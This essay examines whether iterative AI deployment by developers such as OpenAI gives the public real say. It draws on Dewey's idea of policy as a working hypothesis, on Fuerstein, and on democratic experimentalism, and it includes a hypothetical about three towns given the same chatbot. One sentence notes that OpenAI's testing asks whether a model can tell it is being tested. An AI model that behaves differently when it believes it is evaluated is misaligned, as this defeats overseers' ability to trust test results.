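# Iterative AI deployment: democratic experiment or technocratic fait accompli?

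## What iterative deployment is and what developers claim for it

Iterative deployment means releasing successive AI models and using the lessons of each release to shape the next. OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, is its best-known advocate and presents it as a safety strategy. The opposite approach would be to develop a very powerful system in private and then release it to an unprepared world. Developers, the companies that train frontier models (the most capable of their time), decide whether, when and how to release them.

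OpenAI also makes a political claim for iterative deployment. It says gradual release gives people time to get used to AI and lets them take part in deciding what AI should become. How far this is possible depends partly on what a release consists of, because a model reaches the public in several steps, some much harder to reverse than others.

### The steps of a release

To train a model, a developer passes a vast body of text, images and code through a neural network and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the network predicts the material well. Further training, often by reinforcement learning (which uses feedback to improve how a model behaves), turns the network into a usable assistant. The final weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone with these files and enough computing power can run the model, so other people can use it only with the permission of someone who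 holds the files.

Testing takes place during and after training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring of training and of staff use, simulated deployment, and adversarial audits. Some results determine whether a model can be released. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. In September 2026, OpenAI classed a model as Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws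 and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Next, the developer's own employees start to use the model. OpenAI calls this internal deployment, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, places it between research and external deployment. OpenAI can therefore describe a model as "deployed" even if the public has never seen it.

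Developers often give outsiders access in stages too. Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, at first restricted a powerful model to cybersecurity defenders and providers of critical infrastructure. It then released the model, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June 2026 (X-Risk Daily, 2026). The public usually gets access through an app or through an interface that lets other companies' software call the model. In both cases the weights stay on computers that the developer controls.

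Some developers go further and let anyone download the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats this as a separate decision and proposes a tiered approach in which openness depends on demonstrated safety and the risks of each case, not on ideology or precedent.

A developer can take back most of these steps. It can halt training, and because the model runs on its machines, it can also cut off access for staff, selected partners or the whole public. OpenAI's *When progress requires pacing* explained that in August 2026 the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, while its products stayed on sale. Once people download a model's weights, however, copies spread beyond the developer's reach, and anyone who holds one can retrain it to remove safeguards. Withdrawing a model also does not undo what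 people have already done with it. A firm may have reorganised its work around the service, a school may have changed its examinations, and an attacker may have used what the model found.

### From GPT-2 to "Our principles"

The strategy grew out of OpenAI's release of GPT-2, a program that continued any text it received. When the company announced the model in February 2019, it held back the full version over fears of malicious use. It published larger and larger versions during the year and the full weights in November. According to OpenAI's 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company had then expected artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI systems generally smarter than humans), to arrive in a sudden jump. If progress comes in one jump, developers can learn little about strong systems from weak ones. They can only practice by treating each current system with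 more caution than its abilities seem to warrant.

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the company had decided that the best way to a safe future was to put the technology into many hands, so that people could get used to it and quickly expose its flaws. OpenAI has since likened the release to a Rorschach test for the field, in which those who expected a sudden leap in progress saw a setback for safety and those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn.

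The fullest early statement of the strategy is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023. It proposed deploying successively more powerful systems to gain real-world experience with them and avoid situations in which humanity has one chance to get things right. OpenAI would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for instance because releases were empowering malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. The 2025 statement kept the strategy and described possible changes: testing in secure settings, giving access only to trusted users, or releasing tools that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself.

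In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) called the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "a misplaced worry", but he credited that fear with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considered one of the most important things the company had worked out. He was judging in hindsight and from one rather weak model. A defender of the original caution could add that holding the model back had few drawbacks and gave the company time to watch what people did with the smaller versions.

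By the summer of 2026, the emphasis had moved from release to what OpenAI calls resilience. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) described the company's first phase as pure research and its second as deploying systems and learning from their use. They announced a third phase, devoted to making advanced AI abundant and affordable for everyone. By resilience they mean the organisations, systems and individuals that help a society anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seatbelts, licences, crash tests and traffic laws. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* draws the same lesson from fire, which burned down cities before societies learned to build with fire-resistant materials.

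OpenAI also has a commercial reason for wide release, which it openly acknowledges. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, describes a flywheel in which better models bring more users and revenue, which pays for the computing power behind the next generation. In August 2026 OpenAI said that it had more than a billion users and that broad access made its business stronger. This commercial motive doesn't refute the safety argument, but OpenAI would have it even if that argument were weak. Its frequent releases are therefore not in themselves evidence that it believes in learning from them.

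### Three claims that the texts run together

Across these documents OpenAI makes three separate claims for iterative deployment, sometimes within a single paragraph.

One claim developers make is that releasing products helps them learn, because real use exposes threats and failures that guide the next round of safety research and so make the products safer. A drug company learns in much the same way when it collects reports of side effects after a medicine goes on sale.

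Another argument is that gradual deployment helps society adjust by making AI less of a surprise. According to the 2023 statement, a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions "time to understand what's happening", to experience the benefits and downsides for themselves, to adapt the economy and to put regulation in place.

The claim about steering, in the next sentence, is that gradual release also allows "people collectively to figure out what they want". Altman repeated the idea in 2026, writing that society needs to contend with each new level of capability and find the best path forward together.

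Only the steering claim is about democracy. A developer can learn from its users without giving them any say, and a town can adjust to a motorway that nobody there wanted. Evidence that ChatGPT became safer between versions, or that schools found ways to cope with it, therefore supports the claims about learning and adjustment but not the claim about steering. Even if deployment helps people work out what they want, they are steering only if they can also get it.

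OpenAI wrote in 2023 that society and AI will "co-evolve", and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) and Altman's essay of April 2026 both returned to the word. Co-evolution means that two things change in response to each other, which can happen without either choosing anything, as with bees and flowers. The word therefore makes it easy to slide from the claim that society and AI will adapt to each other to the claim that society will choose AI's direction. When Altman told an interviewer in August 2026 that "society and the model will evolve together", SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) took him to mean that social choices should set AI's direction. That reading is reasonable because he had just said that people should "deeply control the future", but "evolve together" does not imply choice on its own.

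### The argument in numbered premises

OpenAI has never set out the steering claim as a formal argument. Put together from its statements, it runs as follows.

1. Nobody can foresee the consequences of a new model in the laboratory.
2. Releasing models in small steps reveals those consequences while the stakes are low.
3. People and institutions respond to what they see.
4. Their responses shape what comes next.
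5. Therefore society shares in steering the technology.

For premise 1, the 2023 statement points out that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, which makes it very difficult to plan in a vacuum. The November 2025 statement adds that effects on jobs have been hard to anticipate, partly because the strengths and weaknesses of AI systems differ so much from those of people. Tests also have limits. In its account of how it measures alignment, OpenAI discusses whether results carry over to real conditions and whether a model can tell that it is being tested. But OpenAI found Astra's cyber capabilities by evaluating the model, and it uses simulated deployments to try to learn before release some of what it would otherwise learn from release. The premise is strongest for social consequences, such as effects on work or schooling, which do not occur in a laboratory, and weaker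 for dangerous technical skills.

Premise 2 depends on progress being smooth, so that each model resembles the last and experience with one is a guide to the next. OpenAI holds this view with reservations. The 2025 statement calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and Altman expects the emergent behaviour of AI systems to become increasingly hard to predict. The premise also requires the stakes to be low when the lesson is learned. OpenAI's recent practice suggests that it no longer assumes this. In 2026 it began to apply safeguards earlier in training and across more of its internal testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If a training run needs such documentation, some of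 the risk arises before there is a release for anyone outside the company to learn from.

The case for premise 3 is that societies did respond to fire, electricity and cars. They responded slowly, however, and OpenAI concedes that these precedents may not hold for AI. It distinguishes two schools of thought. If AI is a "normal technology" like the printing press or the internet, people will have a chance to adapt and ordinary public policy should work. If superintelligence instead develops and spreads at unprecedented speed, people may not be able to adapt quickly enough in the usual way, and OpenAI would not expect typical regulation to do much either.

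Premises 2 and 3 are also in tension. Suppose capability grows at a rate *r* and a developer releases a model every *t* months. The step between models is then *s* = *r* × *t*. Premise 2 requires a small *s*, so that no release is a shock, and premise 3 requires a large *t*, so that legislatures, schools and courts can react before the next model arrives. For a given *r*, a developer can shrink the step only by releasing models more often. When *r* rises, steps must grow or intervals must shrink, and the only way to have both small steps and long intervals is to lower *r*. Altman and Pachocki come close to granting this when they call for an international organisation that could make it possible to slow frontier development, so that resilience, safety and alignment can keep pace.

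The democratic argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is ambiguous. People respond to a model by subscribing or cancelling, by complaining, by answering a company's request for comments, and through the laws their parliament passes. These responses can shape what comes next in very different ways. In Lehane's flywheel, a subscription helps to pay for the next and more capable model whether or not the subscriber wants one, while a law can forbid that model. Premise 4 supports the conclusion only if the responses that count come from the people whom AI affects, including those who never use it, and if they influence the large decisions as well as the details of the product.

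### Promises of public involvement

OpenAI has added promises to this argument, and their wording has grown stronger over time. In 2023 it called for "public consultation for major decisions", said that developers like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and hoped that the world's institutions would eventually agree on broad limits on the use of AI. Later that year Altman and two other OpenAI founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wanted the limits and goals of very powerful systems to be decided democratically, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. In its 2025 statement on safety, OpenAI cited two steps in that direction: grants for experiments with democratic input, and an invitation to comment on the Model Spec, its document on how its models should behave. In November 2025 the company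 put "accountability to public institutions" first among its aims for oversight, adding that the way to achieve it might have to differ from the past.

In April 2026 Altman went further, writing that OpenAI needs to give everyone access to AI and also ensure that key decisions about it are made "via democratic processes" and not only by AI labs. In June he and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, looked forward to a transition in which "we collectively decide the path". The latest statement in the series, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), refers to "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build".

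A company that consults the public may adopt or ignore the input it collects, whereas a democratic process for key decisions would bind the company even when it disagreed. Neither the 2023 statement nor *Our principles* specifies which decisions count as major or key, who would convene the public, or what would happen if the public said no. Access to the technology is sometimes treated as a substitute for a say in decisions about it. In its public policy agenda (2026), OpenAI says it wants people to have "real agency to shape the AI future they want", and gives this as the reason for making the technology freely and safely accessible.

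The same agenda also includes measures to move authority out of the company. It supports state laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois, with public reporting of safety incidents and enforceable accountability, and proposes that Congress require federal evaluations of the most capable models. Under the agenda, a comprehensive federal framework, once in place, would override state laws on the same risks. In October OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposed an iterative approach to legislation, in which governments would establish safeguards now, learn from experience and strengthen the rules as capabilities grow.

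### Experiment or technocracy

Technocracy is rule in which technical experts decide the goals of policy as well as the means. A town council is technocratic if it lets engineers decide whether the town should have a bridge and who should pay for it, rather than only how to build it.

Expert testing before a release is compatible with democracy in this sense, as long as someone other than the experts has decided which risks are worth running and for what purpose. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, doubt that this condition holds at present. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had both called for a slower pace and promised independent evaluators access to their systems, Landemore and Tang (September 2026) objected in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the evaluators would still be applying risk thresholds defined by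 the labs. They want a citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, to help set the pace.

OpenAI argues that the public, by living with each model in turn, is already taking part in an experiment whose results it can use. The philosopher John Dewey, who treated policy as a working hypothesis, would have asked who framed the experiment, who can observe the results and who can revise the plan. The question is whether the people affected by iterative deployment have a real part in the framing, observing and revising, or whether each release reaches them as a fait accompli, a decision carried out before they could contest it and hard for them to undo.

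## Dewey's idea of policy as a working hypothesis

John Dewey (1859–1952) was an American philosopher and one of the leading pragmatists, though he preferred to call his outlook "experimentalism". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy*, he understood inquiry as problem-solving that begins when people's usual ways of doing things run into trouble and ends in a solution that is always provisional. He thought this was as true of ethics and politics as of science. Dewey (1927) applied this view to politics in *The Public and Its Problems*, where he defined a public and, in the last chapter, proposed that people treat policies as working hypotheses.

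### Who belongs to a public

Dewey starts from the fact that what people do has consequences for others. The direct consequences of a transaction fall on the people engaged in it, and the indirect ones fall on people outside it. A conversation between two people is private if it makes no difference to anyone else, but not if they are merchants planning to monopolise a market. Dewey defines a public as everyone who is affected so much by the indirect consequences of transactions that people think it necessary to look after those consequences systematically.

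One of his examples is the blood feud. An injury and its revenge once concerned only two people. Then friends and relatives joined in, and the quarrel could entangle whole families for generations. When people recognised this wider harm, those affected became a public and set up ways of settling such disputes. Dewey's definition therefore requires both that consequences spread and that people notice them. If nobody has traced a harm to its source, its victims do not form a public.

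According to Dewey, consequences become important enough to call for public attention when they reach far in space or time, are settled and recurring, or are irreparable. He admits that these are all matters of degree, and he thinks people can find the line between private and public business only by experiment.

On this definition, a chatbot's public includes people outside the transaction between user and developer, such as a teacher who has to mark essays that a machine may have written, or a translator whose clients have left. Users can belong to the public too, since other people's use affects them. When OpenAI learns from its billion users, it learns mostly from parties to its own transactions, and it will find out what happens to everyone else only if it investigates.

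Dewey also thought that new technology keeps producing publics that cannot act. Inventions change how people deal with one another and therefore who bears the consequences, but the existing political institutions developed to serve an earlier public, and those who run them hold on to their power. The new public stays unorganised for a long time. This is a problem for the developers' premise that people respond to what they see, because people can feel the effects of a release and have no organised body through which to respond.

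### The passage on working hypotheses

In his last chapter, Dewey argues against what he calls absolutistic thinking. Someone who holds individualism or collectivism as a doctrine knows in advance what has to be done, and so never has to find out what a particular measure does in a particular place. Dewey wants people to think experimentally instead, using concepts and theories as tools of inquiry that they reshape as they go, and treating policies as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed".

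Dewey says people must subject a policy to "constant and well-equipped observation" of its consequences and to "ready and flexible revision" in light of what they observe. "Constant" rules out relying on a single review at the end, and "well-equipped" means that observers need data and instruments. "Ready" revision comes soon after the evidence, and "flexible" revision can change part of a policy without scrapping the whole.

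Dewey uses "experimental" to mean "a certain logic of method", not primarily experiments like those in laboratories, so a policy can be held as a hypothesis without a control group. A town that closes a street to cars for a summer, counts the accidents and then decides whether to continue is doing what he asks. A company that shows two versions of a product to two random groups of users is running an experiment in the laboratory sense, but by Dewey's standard it is executing a programme if nothing it learned could lead it to withdraw the product.

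Revising a policy can also mean revising its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker who finds a giant rock on the path to the beach. The walker can go round it, climb it or blow it up, but can also ask how much getting to the beach matters. A developer that changes its safeguards, prices and tone after every release, but treats the next, more capable model as settled, is revising only its means. OpenAI's 2023 promise to change course if the balance of benefit and harm shifted goes further on paper. It gives the policy the form of a working hypothesis, because OpenAI said what would count against it. But the company would decide for itself whether the balance had shifted.

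### Where the three tests come from

The tests of observation and revision come directly from this passage, but the test of framing does not. Dewey is describing how people should treat a policy once they have one, and a dictator or a well-run company could meet both of his conditions by watching the results closely and changing course quickly. In other parts of the book, he explains why it matters who frames the policy.

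Framing concerns who decides what is tried and why. In the book's fifth chapter, *Search for the Great Community*, Dewey defines democracy from the individual's standpoint as having "a responsible share according to capacity in forming and directing the activities" of one's groups. Someone who can help direct an activity but had no part in forming it has only part of that share. Dewey also thinks history has shown that a government can serve its community only if the community shares in choosing its governors and determining their policies.

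In the same chapter, Dewey argues that knowledge cannot replace framing. Strictly speaking, he says, we can know only what has already happened. A policy depends on a forecast, so people who know the same facts can honestly disagree about what to do next. Better evidence will narrow the disagreement, but somebody still has to choose what to try.

Dewey's passage on hypotheses leaves open who can see the results, since well-equipped observers could all work for the same company. In *Search for the Great Community*, he answers that there can be "no public without full publicity" about the consequences that concern it. He recalls a man with little schooling who said that certain matters would one day be not only found out but known. Dewey treated this as a serious theory of knowledge, in which people fully know a thing only when they have published and shared it. On this view, what a developer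 has learned about its model but kept in its own files has been found out but is not yet known. Dewey also wanted findings to arrive in time, and complained that the social science of his day came too late to affect what the public thought about the decision in front of it.

Revision requires someone who can change or stop the policy, and Dewey again does not say in this passage who that is. Elsewhere he says that a public becomes organised when it has officials with the power to look after the consequences that concern it, so people who can only complain still lack the means of revision. His remarks on irreparable harm imply that revision must also come in time. He notes that education works best in childhood and that people can rarely make up for its neglect later, so authority to change a school policy is worth much less to a child who has already left school.

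The three tests are therefore a reconstruction, since Dewey never listed them. The famous passage alone supplies only two, and neither rules out an attentive and benevolent company acting on its own.

### What Dewey leaves to experts

Dewey was writing partly in reply to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who doubted that ordinary citizens could judge public affairs. Dewey agreed that no citizen is competent to judge everything. He thought inquiry was a job for experts, who discover and make known the facts on which policies depend, but he said their skill is "not shown in framing and executing policies". Everyone else needs only the ability to judge what the facts mean for their common concerns.

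Dewey is not quite consistent about this. A few pages earlier he said that people acquire expertise most easily in technical matters of administration and execution, which presuppose that someone has already framed the general policy well. So it's unclear how much of the execution he would leave to experts, though the two remarks agree on framing.

The best-known image in the book is that the person who wears the shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. This is an argument for consulting the public, though people often take it as one for giving the public control. The shoemaker needs only to hear where the shoe hurts, and a company can learn that from a good complaints desk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point: taken in isolation, the argument makes participation a means of keeping an elite informed, and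 requires little of it. The wearer in the example also already has the shoe, and nobody asked him whether he wanted a different kind.

On a strong reading of Dewey, publics must frame the hypotheses themselves. This reading rests on his passages about forming activities and determining policies, and on his claim that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve. Even these passages support only a share in framing the hypotheses, since Dewey qualifies participation with "according to capacity" and expects publics to act through officials. He would accept a legislature setting a technology's purpose and limits and leaving the design to engineers, but he would object if the engineers also chose the purpose and then asked people about their experience of the technology.

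The weak reading also demands more of developers than it seems to. Dewey writes that a government of experts is an oligarchy if the masses have no chance to inform the experts of their needs, and he adds that this must happen in ways that "force the administrative specialists to take account of the needs". Even if the public's only role is to tell experts what it needs, purely advisory consultation falls short because developers can ignore it.

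Dewey also doubted that experts could rule for long on their own. Supporters of expert rule said that the masses were too ignorant, jealous and unstable to govern. Dewey replied that, if so, the masses would hardly submit quietly to government by intellectuals. He thought the experts could stay in power only by serving "big economic interests" or by allying with the masses, who would then have a share in government.

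Dewey made this point to argue against a theory, and he offered no case to support it. It is still relevant to AI because most of the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that sells it. This does not show that commercial interests determine their findings, but their approval of a release does not give the public an expert opinion independent of the company's.

### Which kind of adapting

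Developers say that gradual release gives society time to adapt. A distinction in Dewey's *A Common Faith* (1934), a book about religion, helps to show what this could mean. In a passage quoted in Hauptli's *Lecture Supplement on Dewey's A Common Faith* (2026), Dewey locates the religious quality of an experience in its effect, a "better adjustment in life and its conditions". He then distinguishes several things that people call adjustment.

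In accommodation, we change some of our habits to fit conditions we cannot change, such as the weather, or a fall in income when there is no other recourse. This is mainly passive, and if it spreads to the whole of life it becomes resignation. Adaptation is more active, because we change the conditions to suit our needs, as when a family rebuilds a house after the household changes or farmers irrigate dry land. The word fits the rest of Dewey's philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Dewey* says he saw minds as "engines of active adaptation" rather than passive observers.

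In ordinary English, and in developers' usage, "adapt" covers both accommodation and adaptation in Dewey's sense. When OpenAI says that gradual release gives the economy time to adapt, it takes the model as given and expects jobs and firms to change around it, which is largely accommodation. When it adds that governments will have time to put regulation in place, it describes adaptation in Dewey's sense, because a law can change the model. Altman and Pachocki's example of the car also mixes the two. Driving licences prepared people to use cars, but seatbelts and crash tests changed the cars themselves, which required someone with the power to make demands of manufacturers.

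Most of the time, though, developers describe AI as something that arrives and that society adapts to. When OpenAI warns that superintelligence might come too fast for people to adapt in the usual way, it treats that arrival like the weather in Dewey's example, which is strange because OpenAI is building the technology.

Dewey had used the verb "accommodate" seven years earlier, while explaining why political systems differ so much. A society has some tolerance, he wrote, and measures that were in no way inevitable "are accommodated to after they have once been taken". He meant this as an observation, not a complaint. But if he is right, the fact that people have got used to chatbots is very weak evidence that they would have chosen them.

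### The developers' case in Dewey's own terms

In some ways Dewey supports the developers' side. In his second chapter he calls invention a peculiarly personal act, because a new idea has to occur to a particular person. Most people dislike having their habits unsettled, so about the most he expects of a state is that it tolerate new ideas "without undue meddling". He even thinks people would have destroyed most inventions as wicked if they had foreseen the long-run effects on their habits. A developer could fairly add that anyone voting on ChatGPT before its release would have had to guess at its effects.

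Dewey's definition of a public also seems to support developers' case for release. A public forms when people perceive consequences, and they cannot perceive the social consequences of an unreleased model. On this argument, release creates a public that secret development would keep from forming.

Dewey gives part of the answer on the next page. His remark about meddling concerns the production of new ideas. He says that once an instrument is in common use and other customary activities depend on it, it tends to come within the scope of the state. Anyone may make a track through a forest, but highways are usually public concerns, because they affect everyone who depends on what travels along them. A chatbot that people can easily do without is like the track. It becomes more like a highway when teachers set homework assuming that pupils have it, or when employers stop hiring people who don't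 use it.

Dewey treats unpredictability as a reason to set general rules that apply before anyone knows how a particular case will turn out, rather than as a reason to wait and see. Because the public cannot forecast all the consequences of what people do, he says, it establishes "certain dikes and channels" that keep their actions within limits and make the results moderately predictable. Such rules are compatible with iterative deployment, since a company can release models in steps within public limits. But developers, who start from the same premise as Dewey, can't use unpredictability to justify the absence of limits.

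Dewey's position is compatible with part of the developers' case. He gives no support to a public veto over research, and he would probably regard requiring a licence for every small trial as undue meddling. But he does not accept that the freedom to invent something includes the right to set the terms of its use once everyone depends on it.

In the more recent *Democratic Experiments*, the philosopher Michael Fuerstein goes further, arguing that people can test some moral beliefs only by living with a change. The US Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954, and the authorities enforced the decision despite massive opposition that faded only over many years. Same-sex marriage began to gain broad support in the United States only after a series of victories in courts and legislatures. In both cases, reformers had tried and failed to persuade a large part of the population, and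 wider agreement came after the change.

His explanation is that moral judgement depends partly on emotion, and that our emotional responses to other people depend on how we live with them. Segregation kept white Americans from the kinds of contact that might have changed their minds about it. Debate under such conditions tends to favour existing arrangements, because those arrangements have shaped the people debating. He also draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's history of abolition in Britain. Before emancipation, people assumed that freed slaves would work only as much as they needed to survive. Emancipation proved them wrong and undermined the belief that black people were lazy by nature.

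A developer could say the same about AI. People who have never lived with it may answer out of habit or disgust when asked whether it is sad or sensible for a lonely person to confide in a machine, or whether a pupil who drafts an essay with one is cheating or learning. A vote taken before they have that experience would only record their prejudice. This is a serious argument against the view that a community must always deliberate until it agrees before it acts.

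It is an argument for trying things, however, and Fuerstein is careful about the conditions. He defines a democratic experiment as one that begins with lasting dissatisfaction in some part of society and a hypothesis about what would relieve it. Black families and gay couples had such a grievance, and they pressed for the change themselves. Some AI products also address a grievance (many pupils cannot afford a tutor), but a new general-purpose model usually starts from what has become technically possible. Fuerstein also says that successful experiments typically start small, perhaps in a single workplace or classroom, and invite broad public debate before anyone goes further. He adds that reformers should make appropriate concessions to their opponents.

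He requires a society that distributes political power fairly, protects civil liberties and lets people of all kinds take part in public life. He does not require a majority vote, since the Supreme Court is not a majoritarian body, and he accepts that an experiment can start with a minority that has found a way to bring about change. His reason for requiring these social conditions becomes clear when he raises an objection to his own theory. If our surroundings shape our moral judgement, the objection goes, we will come to approve of whatever we live with. A country that made its racial segregation even worse might end up thinking it even more just.

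Fuerstein replies that in a democracy, bad changes tend not to last, because the people who suffer most from them can recognise the harm, persuade others and gather enough power to undo it. Approval is evidence that a change was good only if people who disapproved had a real chance of reversing it. If people have grown comfortable with AI since 2022, as a company may claim, they may approve of it or may merely have accommodated themselves to it. The two look alike until someone tries to reverse a release and either succeeds or fails.

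Either side can draw only limited support from Fuerstein. He expects moral beliefs to change slowly, often over several generations, but developers release new models months apart, so each model would be replaced long before his kind of test was complete. His examples are changes he already regards as progress, and he doubts that any general argument links moral progress to better moral understanding. He recommends his approach mainly for cases in which existing practice keeps social groups apart or leads one to look down on another. A decision about whether a school should have a chatbot may not be such a case.

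### Three towns with the same chatbot

In a hypothetical case, pupils in three towns get the same chatbot from the same developer in the same month. The results are also identical, with marks in mathematics going up a little and pupils getting slightly worse at writing without help, so differences in benefit don't affect the comparison.

In the trial town, the council votes to try the chatbot for one term because the school is short of mathematics teachers. It agrees on the measures beforehand (marks, unaided writing and teachers' working hours), promises to publish them and sets an end date, after which the school stops using the chatbot unless the council votes to keep it. In the feedback town, the chatbot appears in the school's software with a form for pupils and teachers to send the developer feedback. In the phone town, nobody in authority acts, and most of the pupils have the chatbot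 on their phones by the time the head teacher hears of it.

| | Framing | Observation | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial town | The council, for a stated purpose | Anyone who reads the published measures | The council; the trial ends unless it votes again |
| Feedback town | The developer | The developer, from forms and usage data | The developer; the town can ask |
| Phone town | The developer, and each pupil separately | The developer in part; teachers by guesswork | Each pupil separately, and the developer |

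The trial town comes closest to a working hypothesis, but the feedback town has its advantages. A developer that reads the forms every day can correct a fault within a week, while the trial town may have to wait until the end of term. Judged only on constant observation and ready revision, the feedback town could well do better. But it has no say in what the chatbot is for and cannot make the developer act on answers the developer doesn't like. If the developer had to publish the forms and the school could end the arrangement when it chose, the town would gain much of the observation and revision it is missing, though the developer would still have decided which problem the school had.

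The town's trial can go wrong too. The council may measure whatever is easiest to count. Pupils have no vote, and some parents will have voted for the other side. The developer might also update the model halfway through the term, and the town would then be measuring something different in March from what it approved in January, so it needs either a fixed version or notice of every change. An end date helps only if the school can still go back. If teachers have thrown out their old exercises, or a class has missed the months when it would have learned to write a paragraph unaided, switching off the chatbot will not restore them. That risk is small over one term but not over five years, even if the council's resolution calls it a trial.

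The phone town is the hardest to judge. Its pupils chose the chatbot, unlike those in the other towns, though whether a fourteen-year-old's download amounts to consent is a separate question. The school moves its examinations back to pen and paper, which is accommodation. If parents then noticed the decline in writing, compared notes and got the council to demand a version that makes pupils attempt a draft first, they would have become a public in Dewey's sense and begun to adapt the technology to their needs. But they would be acting after habits had formed, and they would depend on the developer's willingness to listen or on a law that could compel it to.

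None of the three towns has any say in whether the developer trains a more capable model next year, or in what it trains that model to do. Even the trial town decided only how to use a product whose purpose and abilities others had settled. To influence those decisions, the towns would have to pool their results and act through some larger body. Dewey left the design of such a body to later writers. In *Search for the Great Community* he called it "somewhat futile" to consider political machinery before a scattered public had found the conditions in which it could recognise itself.

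## Democratic experimentalism as a design for institutions

If the three towns with the same chatbot pooled their results, each could learn from the others. They would need a body to collect the results, common measures to make them comparable, and some assurance that no town would hide poor results. Democratic experimentalism is a design for such bodies. In this design, local units try different ways of reaching shared goals, compare their results in public, and revise both the methods and the goals.

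*A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) describes democratic experimentalism as an exchange. Local governments and other bodies are free to try the solutions they prefer, and in return they share information about how those solutions work. Regulators then use this information to set standards based on the best practice so far. Dorf and Sabel took their philosophy from Dewey but thought he had said little about the institutions of self-government. They teased him for looking forward to a public of "scientist-poets" who read good newspapers and Walt Whitman (quoted in Ralston, 2012, *Dewey and Hayek on Democratic Experimentalism*).

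Dewey's readers could reasonably ask how anyone can plan if every rule is open to revision, and who coordinates a large country if local groups hold the power. In *Democratic Experimentalism*, Sabel and Simon (2017) argue that Dewey's ideas looked confused or utopian because, for much of the twentieth century, people assumed there were only two main kinds of organisation: markets, which run on contracts and prices, and bureaucracies, which run on stable rules issued from the top. They find a third kind in organisations that had to cope with uncertainty, meaning that they could not foresee what would happen or even put a probability on it. Their examples include Toyota and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. AI developers justify iterative deployment by the same kind of uncertainty, so it is fair to compare them with this design.

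### The cycle

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define the design as a cycle of four steps.

First, a centre, a set of local units and outside stakeholders (other people affected by the problem) agree on general goals and ways of measuring progress. The centre and local units can be a national government and its regions, a regulator and the firms it regulates, or a school district and its schools. Sabel and Zeitlin's *Learning from Difference* describes how, in European water policy, the member states and the institutions of the European Union jointly set the goal of "good water status". The phrase has to be general because a clean mountain lake is different from a clean estuary.

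Next, each local unit pursues the goal in its own way. One river authority might pay farmers to use less fertiliser while another builds treatment plants.

In return for this freedom, the units must report regularly and join a review that compares them with units pursuing the same end by other means. A unit that is doing badly must show that it has considered the alternatives and is making plausible changes. The comparison is useful only if the units use different methods. If every authority builds the same plant, their reports will show how well the plant works but not whether it would have been better to pay the farmers.

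Finally, the participants use the results to revise the goals, the measures and the procedures for making decisions, and the cycle starts again.

The design is democratic because outsiders help to set the goals and the goals stay open to revision. A chain of coffee shops could do most of what the design requires without being democratic. Head office could let branches try different layouts, compare their sales and change its plans. The chain might be very good at experimenting, but nobody outside the company would have a say in what counted as success.

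Participation need not be voluntary either. Sabel and Simon point out that units that withhold or falsify information can lose access to valuable markets or even face criminal sentences.

### Four working practices

Day-to-day learning in these organisations depends on four practices, one of which is a way of rewriting rules. Workers normally follow the rules but are supposed to depart from a rule when following it would defeat its purpose. They have to report the departure, which leads to a review, and if the reviewers agree with the worker, they change the rule for everyone. A conventional bureaucracy punishes or ignores such departures, so it learns nothing about the rule.

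Root-cause analysis means tracing an unexpected failure back to its origin in the system. Simon (2011), in *The Institutional Configuration of Deweyan Democracy*, illustrates it with Toyota's factories. In an older car plant, a worker who found dirt on a fender might paint over it and leave the repair to a later department. At Toyota, the worker pulls a cord that stops the line, and a team gathers to find out where the dirt came from. The rule of thumb is to ask "why" five times. For example, machine A might be broken because nobody maintained it. The maintenance crew had no time because it was always repairing machine B. Machine B kept jamming because heat had warped a part, and the part overheated because of a design flaw. Repairing only machine A would leave that flaw in place. Airlines and nuclear plants likewise investigate near misses, before anyone gets hurt.

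In peer review, workers explain particular decisions to colleagues, who question them and evaluate their work. Sabel and Simon stress that frontline staff know things their superiors don't, and so should have a formal role in revising the rules.

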